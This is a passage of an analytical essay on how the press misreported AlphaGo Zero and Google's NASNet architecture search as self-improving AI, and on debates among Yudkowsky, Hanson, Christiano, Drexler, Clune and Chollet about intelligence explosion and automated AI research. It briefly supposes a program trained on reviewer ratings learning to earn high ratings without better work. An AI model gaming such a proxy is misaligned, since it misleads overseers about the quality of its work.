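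The mistake by the magazine and Etzioni is understandable. The chart in DeepMind's announcement showed power consumption falling steeply from one version of AlphaGo to the next, and its caption described AlphaGo as "progressively more efficient" without specifying whether this meant playing or training. An expert reading quickly could misinterpret it as easily as a journalist. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* reported that the program had learned in three days "on a smaller computer than the original AlphaGo", but also warned that the method has limits, because Go is a tightly constrained game and many practical problems are too costly to simulate or have unclear rules.

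Technology Networks' *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero* put the saving at "40x less energy" than the version that had beaten Fan Hui, and attributed it to merging two networks into one. DeepMind's chart suggests roughly that figure, but it compares the hardware's power ratings, which measure how much electricity the chips can draw at once, not the total energy a program uses. Part of the saving also came from switching from graphics processors to more efficient chips, as DeepMind's caption acknowledged.

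Google wrote that the large version of NASNet matched SENet with half the computation. That comparison covered processing one image with the finished network and left out the search for the design, which had taken 500 graphics processors four days. The Next Web had claimed in October that Google's machines could do "in hours" what takes the best programmers weeks or months, but the first search had taken weeks.

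The confusion about cost made the other two claims more alarming, because a system that could produce a better successor in a few hours on a handful of chips could go through many generations before anyone noticed. The actual searches were far too slow and expensive for that, and a team had to decide to start each one.

### Careful reporters and an early complaint

Many journalists described the work accurately. On 4 December, BigDATAwire (2017) quoted the analyst James Kobielus, who said that such tools "automatically sort through a huge range of alternatives". That is a good description of a level 2 search, in which a fixed program looks for better learners. The same day, TOP500, a site about supercomputers, reported that the Google team had to redesign the tool before it could handle large collections of images. A month earlier, in the New York Times article *Building A.I. that can build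 A.I.*, Cade Metz (2017) was careful to say only that Google might soon be able to "partly take the humans out" of building AI systems.

Even the more sensational articles often corrected the impression they gave. Alphr opened with a joke about future historians looking back from "their ruined cities" on the birth of NASNet, then acknowledged in the next paragraph that NASNet could only recognise images. People who saw only the headline on social media missed both the joke and the correction.

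Zachary Lipton, then finishing a PhD in machine learning in San Diego, had complained about the general problem in March, before Pichai's talk. In *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, published on Approximately Correct, Lipton argued that the public wanted stories about AI and that too few people could write accurate ones. Lipton had seen this demand while blogging for the data-science site KDnuggets, where articles on deep learning drew roughly ten times as many readers as articles on other subjects. Writers therefore had a good reason to cover deep learning whether or not they understood the research.

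A reader replied that Lipton was "making a mountain out of a molehill", since journalists consistently distinguished AI that does one task from AI that could do anything. Lipton answered that "the majority of the coverage is rubbish", but named a few reporters as exceptions, including Metz, who had "gotten better". Neither had counted any articles. If somebody picks a couple of dozen articles because they discuss machines that build or improve themselves, those articles prove that the misreading occurred and show how it spread, but they don't show how common it was. The selection would look much the same whether one article in five made the mistake or one in five hundred. To measure the frequency, several people would have to read all the year's articles on the two systems and independently mark which ones claimed that a system had improved or copied itself. Readership figures would also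 help, because a single headline in a national newspaper may have reached more people than all the blogs together.

### Facebook's chatbots

A more notorious story from the same summer spread in a similar way. Facebook's AI researchers had trained chatbots to negotiate with each other, and the bots' messages drifted away from normal English. According to Snopes, the story came from a "somewhat dry" blog post of 14 June, which attracted alarming coverage only after Elon Musk warned a meeting of US governors in July about the dangers of AI.

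Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traced the reports back through their sources. Most Indian news organisations had taken the story from the news agency IANS, which cited a Tech Times article of 30 July. That article linked to one published the day before in Inquisitr. By then, reports were presenting the researchers' decision to change an experiment as an emergency. Gizmodo collected headlines in which engineers "panic, pull plug on AI" and a writer wondered whether humans had created Frankenstein.

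Corrections came within days. On 1 August, The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) told other journalists to calm down. Two days later, Sneha's *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (2017) reported that Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, had clarified that they had reprogrammed the bots to use English, not shut them down. The Independent had run one of the alarming headlines, but a version of its article says the researchers ended the chats because they wanted bots that could talk to people, not out of fear.

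In both cases, writers who relied on one another's articles replaced a technical post's explanation of what the researchers were trying to do with something from science fiction. But the Facebook story included a panicked shutdown that never happened, which the people involved could simply deny. The story of the AI child was harder to correct because the event and most of the numbers were real. Its mistakes were about what "outperforms" and "itself" referred to, and it seems to have received no comparable fact-checking.

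The two stories also reinforced each other. In the discussion under Raevenlord's editorial about AutoML, one reader objected that AI was still only advanced recognition and classification. Another replied that people were "vastly underestimating technology" and linked to a report that Facebook's AI had accidentally created its own language as evidence.

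## What did AI safety writers conclude from AlphaGo Zero?

While newspapers were calling AlphaGo Zero self-taught, Yudkowsky and Hanson responded to it by reopening their 2008 debate about an intelligence explosion. They disagreed about whether the program's success was evidence that one was likely, but neither described the program as recursively self-improving. A program can support some steps in the argument for an intelligence explosion without being an example of recursive self-improvement.

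### Foom without self-improvement

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, posted on 20 October 2017, Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side of an earlier debate with Hanson. He began with the program's simplicity. As he remembered the debate, Hanson had doubted that "architecture" (the basic design of a mind, not just the layout of a neural network) mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised parts. Go players had built up centuries of knowledge, including standard corner sequences, tactics and ways of teaching children. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better than the versions that had learned from human games.

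Yudkowsky then discussed whether AI progress comes from one laboratory or many companies. Hanson expected that a company adapting AI to a new field would need many components made by other companies, which would stop any one laboratory from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero needed few such components. Yudkowsky wrote that if others couldn't copy it, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's skill at using published ideas, or both.

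Yudkowsky's last argument was about speed. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any person. DeepMind's researchers had achieved this by improving and simplifying the design, and Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He therefore kept the distinction between rapid gains and self-improvement, which some of the press lost. His case in 2008 had relied mostly on self-improvement and on the leap from primate to human intelligence. He now thought that the debate could start to settle in favour of fast gains before either of those mattered. He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains".

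Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He answered that people had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He argued that Hanson's side could keep expecting slow progress only by assuming that the real world contains vital facts that even a very fast learner could not pick up quickly. Yudkowsky called this a "world-wrecking assumption" because he thought the world would end if people relied on it and it was false. He proposed writing it down and watching for evidence against it.

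Hanson had doubted that AI would progress quickly through self-improvement. A reader of a later discussion thought it was wrong to count fast progress without self-improvement as a further defeat for him. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the forecast of foom depends on several smaller claims: human brains are not close to the best possible, fairly simple algorithms can improve on them, and an AI needn't absorb human culture as slowly as people do. The other claims are that general intelligence is more than a collection of separate skills and that its parts work better together in one mind than spread across many.

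This account of how Go could be relevant is fair, but AlphaGo Zero supports only some of its claims. AlphaGo Zero shows that a relatively simple program can surpass people at one difficult mental task without studying their games. It had only one skill, so it provides little evidence about whether skills develop together or work better when combined in a single mind.

### Hanson's answer: one more tool

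Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could overtake the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy.

Hanson pointed out that computer science had produced simple, general tools with superhuman abilities before. Programs sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, makes superhuman predictions using mostly standard matrix calculations. None of these tools brought human-level AI close. Hanson praised AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and expected more to follow. But programmers solve most problems with complex combinations of simple tools, and in a large system the detail matters more than the choice of a few basic parts. He therefore thought that even the team that found the last tool needed for human-level AI would not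 set off a rapid intelligence explosion, or "foom".

In another post about the Go programs, he made the argument in economic terms. A single invention can transform one product, but it barely changes a nation's output, which combines many products. He compared a Go program to a single product and a human-level AI, which would need a very broad range of abilities, to a whole economy. A sudden gain at Go was therefore not unusual. To change his mind, someone would have to collect data on many software projects and show that some kinds of AI program are both unusually broad and prone to unusually large jumps in ability.

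One reader complained that Hanson was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence, even though a single central tool had replaced the complicated combinations of parts in earlier game programs. Hanson replied that he gave it as much weight as going from N simple general tools to N + 1. He compared it to a big terrorist attack, which is technically evidence that attacks are getting worse. Each day without an attack is evidence that they are not, so over a long period the evidence may cancel out.

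That defence depends on how often such tools appear. Another reader noted that neural networks had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari video games, so AlphaGo Zero was more like the third or fourth example in a trend. If big tools are arriving more often than Hanson's model predicts, the days without one no longer offset them.

The most useful part of the discussion was about what evidence would change people's minds:

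- **Towards foom:** A reader who leaned towards Hanson named two things, a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems gaining ability without becoming more complex. Another wanted evidence that slow human thinking is what holds back important research, for instance by taking up 90% of the time.
- **Away from foom:** A third reader would count it as evidence against foom if researchers worked hard on networks that rewrite their own weights and architecture, and saw no large improvement.

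Only the third reader's proposal tests recursive self-improvement directly. The learned optimizers that later trained their own successors came fairly close to such a test, with mixed results.

Hanson's preferred evidence was the complexity of the strongest and broadest systems, but people disagreed about how to measure it. One reader pointed out that the human genome holds only about 770 megabytes and that people share 98.8% of it with chimpanzees. By that measure, less than 10 megabytes separates the two. Another reader asked whether the womb and the chemistry of the cell also supply instructions. AlphaGo Zero raises a similar problem. Its training program is short, but its trained network contains millions of learned numbers, so whether it is simple depends on whether those numbers are included.

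Language models have since provided better evidence than Go could. One general design can translate, write programs and hold a conversation, which supports Yudkowsky's view on simplicity. Several competing companies build such models, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky later wrote that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was, because systems that generalise had needed so little complexity. He also concluded that if making systems larger can take them past human level, AI might remain for some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence, which weakens the older picture of foom. One critic thought it misleading to place deep learning on a line between the two men's views, because it had contradicted both of them in different ways.

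### How far is Go like other work?

Readers commenting on Hanson's post worked out that AlphaGo Zero's method requires a fully visible game state, a manageable list of separate moves, and rules that give the exact result of each move. One reader suggested that similar systems could derive nuclear physics from the rules for subatomic particles, and then chemistry from nuclear physics. Another objected that Go is easy to simulate, while even a single atom is hard to simulate well.

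AlphaGo Zero depended heavily on fast simulation. It played 4.9 million games in three days, with about 1,500 running at once. A laboratory that ran 1,500 experiments at once, each taking a day, would need nine years to complete as many. AlphaGo Zero also knew the rules of Go, so it could look ahead without error. The laboratory would have to use an imperfect model of the world, and a powerful search might select plans that appear to work only because of the model's mistakes.

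The rules of Go also determine the score of every finished game immediately, without expense or dispute. Testing a new drug or research idea may take years, and experts may still disagree about the result. A quicker measure, such as a reviewer's rating, can stand in for the true score, but a program trained on it may learn to earn high ratings without doing better work.

Yudkowsky's comparison between three days and several centuries measures elapsed time, not experience. A professional who played 1,000 games a year would need 4,900 years to play as many as AlphaGo Zero did in its three-day run. Yudkowsky was right to emphasise speed, which is an advantage wherever a computer can generate the experience. But the result shows little about how fast an AI would learn where experience is slow or expensive to obtain, so it did not test the assumption that Yudkowsky wanted people to write down.

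Most of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee probably came from the redesign rather than from discarding human knowledge. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that basic design matters. But people did the redesign, and the two years of rapid progress show how quickly a skilled, well-funded team could improve a Go program. To conclude that an AI could quickly improve AI, one also has to assume that it could do the team's work and that progress in AI research would come as easily as it did in Go.

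Other developers used DeepMind's method to build strong programs such as Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo. But DeepMind had published the details, and a laboratory that wanted to protect its lead could have kept them secret.

### Christiano's use of the same loop

Yudkowsky mentioned that AlphaGo Zero's training resembled "capability amplification", an idea from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI. Christiano had made the same comparison the day before, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). He was interested in alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims people intend, and called AlphaGo Zero a "nice proof-of-concept" of a promising approach.

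The approach starts with a weak policy, A, which chooses actions quickly but not very well. Each round has two steps:

new A = distill(amplify(old A))

Amplifying a model A means using it many times on one problem to get a better result than a single answer would give. Distilling that result means training A to produce it in one step. In AlphaGo Zero, A is the network, tree search amplifies it, and training on the search's results distills them into the network. Each round of training also strengthens the next search, so the network, in Christiano's words, "chases this moving target".

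Outside Go, A might be a program that answers questions. If asked whether a bridge design is safe, it could work out the weight of the traffic, the strength of the steel and the effect of the wind separately, then combine the answers. Training would teach it to give the combined answer directly, and in the next round it could break down harder questions.

Christiano hoped that a training process like AlphaGo Zero's would avoid a problem with ordinary reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner pursues whatever its reward measures, and nobody knows how to write a reward that captures everything people care about. AlphaGo Zero instead moves towards a policy that its search can no longer improve. If researchers could find a form of amplification that keeps a well-intentioned policy well-intentioned, they could repeat it to produce an AI that was both powerful and aligned. Christiano thought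 that letting a policy "think longer" might preserve its good intentions, but he did not think that tree search would if it pursued a simple goal in the real world.

Readers found weaknesses in both steps, amplification and distillation. One considered safe distillation the hardest part, because ordinary training does not guarantee that the new policy keeps the old one's intentions. Another pointed out that every simulated game of Go has a winner, even if both sides play badly, so amplification always adds information that the network didn't produce. A program that answers its own smaller questions has no such check. Someone replying in the discussion accepted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this respect than amplification in general.

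A later critic complained that Christiano had misdescribed AlphaGo Zero in two ways. Christiano wrote that the program learns to predict moves and winners through supervised learning, meaning from examples with known answers, and that "once we have these two functions" it uses them to search. To the critic, this sounded like the older AlphaGo Fan, which added tree search only after training. Christiano also included "a rollout to see who wins" in the amplification step, but AlphaGo Zero's search did not use rollouts, which are quick games played to the end to judge a position.

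The first complaint is mostly about wording. Christiano's next lines describe the search and the network improving together, which they did not do in AlphaGo Fan. Each update also looks like supervised learning, because the network learns to match search results, although DeepMind calls the whole process reinforcement learning. The critic was right about rollouts, at least in the usual sense of the word. Neither point undermines the comparison, which requires only that the search improves on the network and that the network learns from the result.

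Christiano's account also leaves the amplifying and distilling methods unchanged from round to round, and he did not call this recursive self-improvement.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

People had been arguing about the size of AlphaGo's advance since January 2016, when DeepMind announced the program's victory over Fan Hui. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) collected some of the reactions. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who later wrote *Human Compatible*, about the risks of AI, called it "impressive". Yudkowsky wrote that month that computer Go had moved at least a decade ahead of its trend, and took this as a sign that human-level AI might be closer than people thought.

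Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2021, in long online conversations with Christiano about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Christiano expected a weaker version of any transformative AI to come first and to have large effects of its own. He predicted that the world economy would double within four years before it doubled within one, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky expected AI to pass a threshold, as nuclear weapons had, with much less warning in the economy.

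Christiano at first thought that Yudkowsky was exaggerating AlphaGo's importance, and tried to measure the jump. Before DeepMind's work, Go programs had gained roughly 200 Elo points a year. By DeepMind's ratings, its best system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of about five, so DeepMind was 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano subtracted at least two years for the more powerful hardware used during play, and a little more because self-play tends to inflate ratings. His best overall guess was still "probably 10 years ahead".

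This is very close to what Yudkowsky had written in 2016. By this point they largely agreed on the size of the jump but disagreed about what it implied for AI in general.

Christiano attributed the rapid progress in computer Go to how few people had worked on it seriously. When a well-funded team enters a neglected field, it can make years of progress at once. In a crowded field such as semiconductors, many companies are already looking for every gain, so each new idea adds only a little. He expected AI that improves AI to be so lucrative that its field would be crowded long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky distrusted such explanations because people can nearly always find a smooth trend in hindsight. He didn't remember anyone in the field saying, a year before AlphaGo, that programs were about to overtake the best professionals.

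Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and he cited this as evidence that good forecasters had failed to predict the win. A reader checked and found that on 8 March 2016, the day before the match began, AlphaGo's chance was 65% on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus, a similar site. Neither figure had changed much in the preceding weeks.

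Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters specifically, while both sites also included other people. He linked to one forecast he might have read at the time, but warned that this could be a false memory. Over 80% of the forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance above 20%, so his figure is poor evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

The bigger surprise had come earlier, when DeepMind revealed AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui. Readers recalled that a Metaculus forecast of a program beating a professional had risen from 20% or 30% to about 90%. That rise may overstate the surprise, because the question covered only 2016, and a forecaster could have expected the breakthrough a year or two later. But Bostrom had written in 2014 that programs might beat the world champion "in about a decade" if they kept improving at the recent rate, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years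 later. The corrected figures weaken Yudkowsky's example, but there was still a jump. Yudkowsky also said that AlphaGo Zero had shocked him less than the first AlphaGo.

In the same conversations, Christiano applied the comparison to self-improvement and agreed that "if AI-improving-AI was like AlphaZero, then it would happen extremely fast". But he expected an AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come well before one that is excellent at it, so he thought progress would speed up over several years. The comparison with Go therefore depends on how much effort people will already have put into automating AI research when the decisive advance comes. One reader suggested that even a crowded industry might concentrate on AI that is profitable now and neglect some deeper kind of intelligence, which would leave room for a jump like AlphaGo's.

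That November, Yudkowsky and Christiano applied the argument to a new example, EfficientZero, a program from the same line of research as AlphaZero that had learned to play Atari games from far less practice than its predecessors. Yudkowsky suggested that this falsified Christiano's view. By an outside estimate, the improvement was about fourfold. Christiano replied that progress in the area had already been fast, perhaps twofold one year and fourfold the year before, and that few people were working on it. He said he would be much more surprised if a clever idea from an uncrowded field produced a big commercial application.

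Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for predictions they could bet on. Yudkowsky eventually offered a weak one, that AI would take less and less time to go from first managing a narrow task to surpassing the best people at it. Christiano was happy to bet on specific cases, but he also expected these periods to be fairly short, so the prediction did little to distinguish their views. Alexander described much of the dispute as a contest of analogies, in which each side could always find another invention that had arrived suddenly or gradually. But he accepted that AlphaGo "really was a discontinuous improvement on previous Go engines".

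### Ord's two uses of self-play

The philosopher Toby Ord brought the result to a wider audience in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. In an excerpt published by Nautilus, he described learning to play games as "perhaps the most important sign of things to come". Chess programs had taken from 1957 to 1997 to go from amateur to superhuman play, with extensive expert knowledge. AlphaZero started from scratch and surpassed people and traditional programs in less time than a professional takes to play two games.

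The contrast is striking, but it compares the history of a whole field with a single training run. AlphaZero's score against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, a modest advance on the best chess program of its day. The same method could also reach that level in several games without expert knowledge. This was new, and it was the part of the result that mattered for Ord's argument about more general AI.

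In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled that the most advanced general systems in 2019 had been reinforcement learners such as AlphaGo Zero, and said that AI had changed more since then than the other risks in the book. He returned to the combination of search and training that year in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), which considered what might happen if companies used much more computing power to run their models, including during training. A company could let a model work on a problem for a long time, then train the next model to produce the better answer quickly. Ord thought that the effects might range from a revival of earlier progress to "a form of recursive self-improvement" through repeated amplification and distillation.

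Christiano had seen this loop in AlphaGo Zero, though neither he nor Yudkowsky gave it this name in 2017. If the model only learns to give better answers, using a training method set by people, it is still at level 1. But a language model can work on a much wider range of problems than a Go program can, including how to train language models. If it found a better training method and its developers used that method on its successor, it would have helped improve how the next model learns, which AlphaGo Zero could not have done however many games it played.

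## Was architecture search taken as a sign that AI research could be automated?

Designing neural networks is part of an AI researcher's job, unlike playing Go. People who knew how architecture search worked could see it as an early case of automated AI research without believing that any program had rewritten itself. Eric Drexler and Jeff Clune both did so in long works from 2019, and Google had a more commercial version of the idea. François Chollet, the creator of Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, had argued in November 2017 that AI could help to build AI without causing an intelligence explosion. How far architecture search supports any of these views depends on how much of a researcher's job it did.

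### Six parts of a job

Google's NASNet project involved every step of a researcher's work: choosing a question, defining the options worth trying, writing code, running trials, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next.

| Part of the job | What people did | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Looked for a design they could find on small photographs and reuse on large ones | Nothing |
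| Defining the options | Chose the operations, the two kinds of cell and the number of blocks in each | Nothing |
| Writing code | Wrote the controller and the training programs | Assembled each child network from the controller's choices |
| Running trials | Built the system that shared out the work | Trained and scored 20,000 child networks |
| Interpreting results | Looked for patterns in the best cells and compared the search with chance | Reduced each trial to one accuracy figure |
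| Deciding what to try next | Chose new sizes, training methods and tasks | Chose the next cell |

The software ran nearly all the trials, did a narrow share of three other parts, and did none of the first two. Even small features of the menu came from human trial and error. Zoph and colleagues used five blocks per cell because five gave good results, and wrote that they lacked the computing power to explore the alternatives fully. They had the controller design two kinds of cell because they had found this worked better than using one design for both.

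ScheduledDropPath, the NASNet team's new training method, is an example of what the search could not do. An older method, DropPath, randomly switches off paths through a cell during training, with a fixed probability. It didn't work well on NASNet, but raising the probability steadily during training improved the results significantly. In this small piece of research, people saw a known method fail, thought of a change and tested it. The controller could not have proposed that change, because its search space contained operations for cells, not ways of training them.

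The search did replace one piece of human design. Engineers often gave image networks shortcuts like those in AlphaGo Zero's residual blocks. When the team added such shortcuts between NASNet's cells by hand, the network did not improve, because the controller's designs already had shortcuts. The menu let the controller pass a signal on unchanged and take input from an earlier cell, but nobody programmed it to combine the two.

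### Computation in place of experts

Google's stated aim was narrower than automating research. In a review of its work in 2017, the Google Brain team wrote that it wanted computers to solve new machine-learning problems without an expert stepping in each time. The reasoning was that experts are scarce and spend much of their time trying out designs, which a search can do instead for anyone who pays for the processors. In a 2018 keynote, Google's Jeff Dean estimated that tens of millions of organisations had suitable data but lacked the expertise to use it. He gave architecture search as an example of why they would need 100 times as much computing power.

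Under this plan, the people who build the tools keep their jobs. But the Brain team also made a much larger claim, calling the ability "fundamental" to "truly intelligent systems". A program can fit a network to a new set of photographs without any new idea about how learning works, but general intelligence may require several such ideas.

Rachel Thomas, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had the strongest objection to the practical claim. Thomas (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML*, told a workshop of AutoML researchers that her group had helped those 200,000 people use current methods without drawing on the AutoML literature. One alternative is transfer learning, in which a user takes a network that somebody else has trained and adapts it to a new task. The NASNet team did this when it reused its trained network to locate objects.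 A clinic that wants to sort X-rays could adapt a similar network without running a search. Transfer learning doesn't meet the needs of researchers who want a design that nobody has found yet, so the objection weakens Google's sales pitch more than the idea of automating research.

### Many tools and no self-improver

Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that ordinary tools could lead to an intelligence explosion. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. His January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describes research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate".

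Researchers use improved tools to build better ones, so the technology improves recursively even though no program modifies itself. Each tool could stay at level 1 or 2 while the research operation as a whole reached level 3. Drexler saw "no natural role" in this process for an AI that rewrites itself. Research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, writing benchmarks and searching for architectures, and none of them requires an all-round intelligence. He expected a self-rewriting agent to be harder to build than the tools, and thought the tools might be used to build one.

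Drexler listed architecture search as one of four kinds of automation already under way, along with software toolkits, automatic tuning of settings, and searches for better rules for updating weights. He pointed out that people had to define the search spaces, and he expected new spaces and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". In the meantime, he expected the tools to help people build and test their ideas faster.

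He also said that people can participate in the research, guide it by setting goals and judging results, or monitor it for danger. Only participation, which may slow the research down, puts people inside the loop, so he thought that research could become very fast without losing human oversight. By this standard, the NASNet team did much more than guide, because they also chose the operations the search could use and invented the training method.

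Drexler was less careful about the pace of automation. He wrote that the mechanisms behind a potential explosion were "already in operation", and that the automation of fundamental research tasks was "markedly accelerating". For the second claim he cited five papers, including one on architecture search, but all five date from 2017, so they cannot show that the work was speeding up.

The main weakness of the three-step argument is that its first step assumes nearly all of the conclusion. Anyone who accepts that AI will automate all human tasks has already accepted that it will automate research, whether or not architecture search exists. Drexler acknowledged that his model makes no assumption about how fast or in what order tasks will be automated. But the order matters, because the tasks that people still do limit how fast the whole project can go. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which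 people spend 40 running trials and picking the next design. A search that does this work in four days cuts the project to 64 days, making it about 1.6 times as fast. Even an instant search would leave 60 days of other work. To make the project ten times as fast, the tools would have to remove 90 of the 100 days.

Counting days understates what a search can contribute, since no team would test 20,000 designs by hand. Drexler also argued that people who think only about full automation overlook how partial automation speeds up further automation. His argument is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses narrow tools, but it gives no reason to expect an intelligence explosion until those tools can do most of AI research.

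The tools also might not stay separate. Drexler conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe AI services and unsafe agents, and he expected people to build such agents eventually unless someone prevented it. He thought the practical incentives to build them were weak, because a collection of services could do the same work. But an owner might pay a great deal for a single system that earns money with hardly any supervision.

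### Learning the whole design

Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, wanted to automate how the options were defined too. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn how to produce general AI, so that researchers would not have to invent every component and then work out how to combine them. Clune thought that combining dozens or hundreds of components by hand might take an effort like the Apollo programme.

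Clune's argument starts from the history of computer vision. Programmers first tried to write whole vision systems by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures, and used machine learning to combine them. From about 2012, networks learned the detectors as well, and worked better. Clune expected architectures, learning algorithms and training environments to be learned in the same way. If all three efforts worked, he thought, they should together produce general AI. He cited evolution as evidence that this was possible, since a simple process had produced the human mind, though with an "unfathomable" amount of computation.

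Architecture search was Clune's main evidence that the trend away from hand design had reached neural networks themselves. He noted that automatically found networks had set records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which "armies of human scientists" had already worked on for years. He wrote that searches were "sometimes" finding better architectures than people had, and thought it reasonable to assume that they would replace hand design over the coming years and decades. The amount of computation they needed didn't worry him, because training deep networks had also been computationally demanding in 2010.

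The vision networks of 2012 learned detectors that nobody had programmed, but the NASNet search arranged operations that people had already invented. Clune's own list of building blocks that a search might discover includes convolution and pooling, and the NASNet search was given both from the start. Its record came from rearranging known parts, so it is weak evidence that a search can invent new ones. AutoML-Zero, published a year after Clune's list, was a better test of that, and it mostly rediscovered what people already knew.

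Clune saw the same limitation in self-play. He wrote that no amount of self-play in Go would produce an agent that could drive, write poetry or do science, because the environment never changes. He therefore wanted a program to generate the environments too, and considered this the hardest of the three parts.

He and his colleagues had made a start with a program called POET, which generates obstacle courses for simulated walking robots. When a robot does well enough on its course, POET copies the course and changes it slightly. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots, then starts a copy of the best performer on it. A robot trained on one course sometimes does better on another than the robot already there, so swapping it in can restart stalled progress. POET therefore raises the difficulty without a person designing each course. But it can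 vary only the hills, gaps and tree stumps, because the simulator people wrote contains nothing else. POET chooses tasks from a space that people defined, as the NASNet controller did with cells.

As a remedy, Clune proposed having neural networks generate the environments, since in theory they could represent any environment. The generator would still need an objective. He suggested rewarding environments in which agents learn something new and can use skills from earlier ones, but he did not expect any of his ideas to simply work. Deciding what is worth learning is close to choosing a research question, the first part of a researcher's job, and Clune acknowledged that he had not solved that problem.

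He treated architecture search as one of three parts and said that people would still have to supply some of the starting materials, so he didn't mistake it for an automated researcher. He extrapolated from the tool to the researcher, and described this as a bet. He thought this route was more likely than hand design to reach general AI first, but with "high uncertainty".

Clune also came closer than Drexler to the older picture of sudden takeoff. He warned that such a project is by definition an attempt to start a "runaway process", and that a scientist might combine the last few ingredients without realising it, though he considered this unlikely soon. But the process need not be recursive. If the outer algorithm stays fixed while it produces better and better learners, as evolution largely did, it remains a level 2 search. It would become recursive only if one of those learners took over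 the search.

### A loop that people closed long ago

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017. In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain achieves little by itself. People design AI with the help of books, computers, mathematics and one another, so he argues that the ability to design AI lies mostly in these shared tools, which already improve one another. He says such systems are common, as when better robots make better robots or investors reinvest their profits, but other parts of the system eventually hold them back. He considers science the closest comparison to a self-improving AI, and because its progress has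 been steady, he expects progress in AI to be steady too.

Chollet had already argued in his 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming* that scientific progress was linear even though the number of scientists and engineers was growing exponentially. In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he agreed that recursive improvement is real but said that "no system exists in isolation", so improving one part makes another the bottleneck.

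None of the passages by Chollet that Yudkowsky answered mentions architecture search. Chollet used Go programs and image classifiers only as examples of how specialised AI was. But architecture search fits his point about bottlenecks well. Once a controller could pick the designs, the limits were the time needed to train the child networks and the quality of the design options that people had written.

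One of Chollet's supporting arguments was poor. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem, as proof that general intelligence cannot exist. But real problems have patterns in common, and a method can be general by exploiting them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained that the theorem is trivial and no use for understanding the limits of AI, though he found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay.

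Yudkowsky's strongest objection was that the slowness of most familiar feedback loops is little evidence of how fast a new one would be. If any process that feeds on its own output counts as recursive self-improvement, then so does the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. He also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks, because people find ways around them.

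Steady progress in the past doesn't settle the matter, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose that each scientific advance takes twice as much work as the one before. If the number of researchers doubles every 20 years, advances arrive every 20 years, which is the steady pattern Chollet described. If the number doubles every two years, they arrive every two years. Now suppose that the advances automate research and so add to the workforce. If each one triples the amount of work the field can do, the next takes two thirds as long. After a first advance that took 20 years, infinitely many more would fit into the next 40 years if no physical limit stopped them. If each one adds only 50%, the next takes a third longer. Chollet's record of science fits all of these cases, because scientific discoveries have not so far added to the research workforce in this way.

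Drexler cited Chollet's essay as an example of scepticism and complacency, which he blamed on the assumption that an intelligence explosion requires a self-improving agent. This was a little unfair, because Chollet, like Drexler, described improvement as spread across a civilisation of people and tools, and his point about bottlenecks applies to Drexler's collection of services as much as to a single machine. They largely agreed about how AI would improve AI but disagreed about whether the remaining bottlenecks would be overcome.

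Yudkowsky offered rough guesses about where those bottlenecks lie. Processors a thousand times as fast might speed up AI research by a factor of five at most. Researchers who thought a thousand times as fast, using only today's computers, might speed it up by a factor of 50. If that is roughly right, human thinking limits AI research more than computing speed does. Architecture search did little to ease that limit, because it used a great deal of computation to replace a small part of the thinking.

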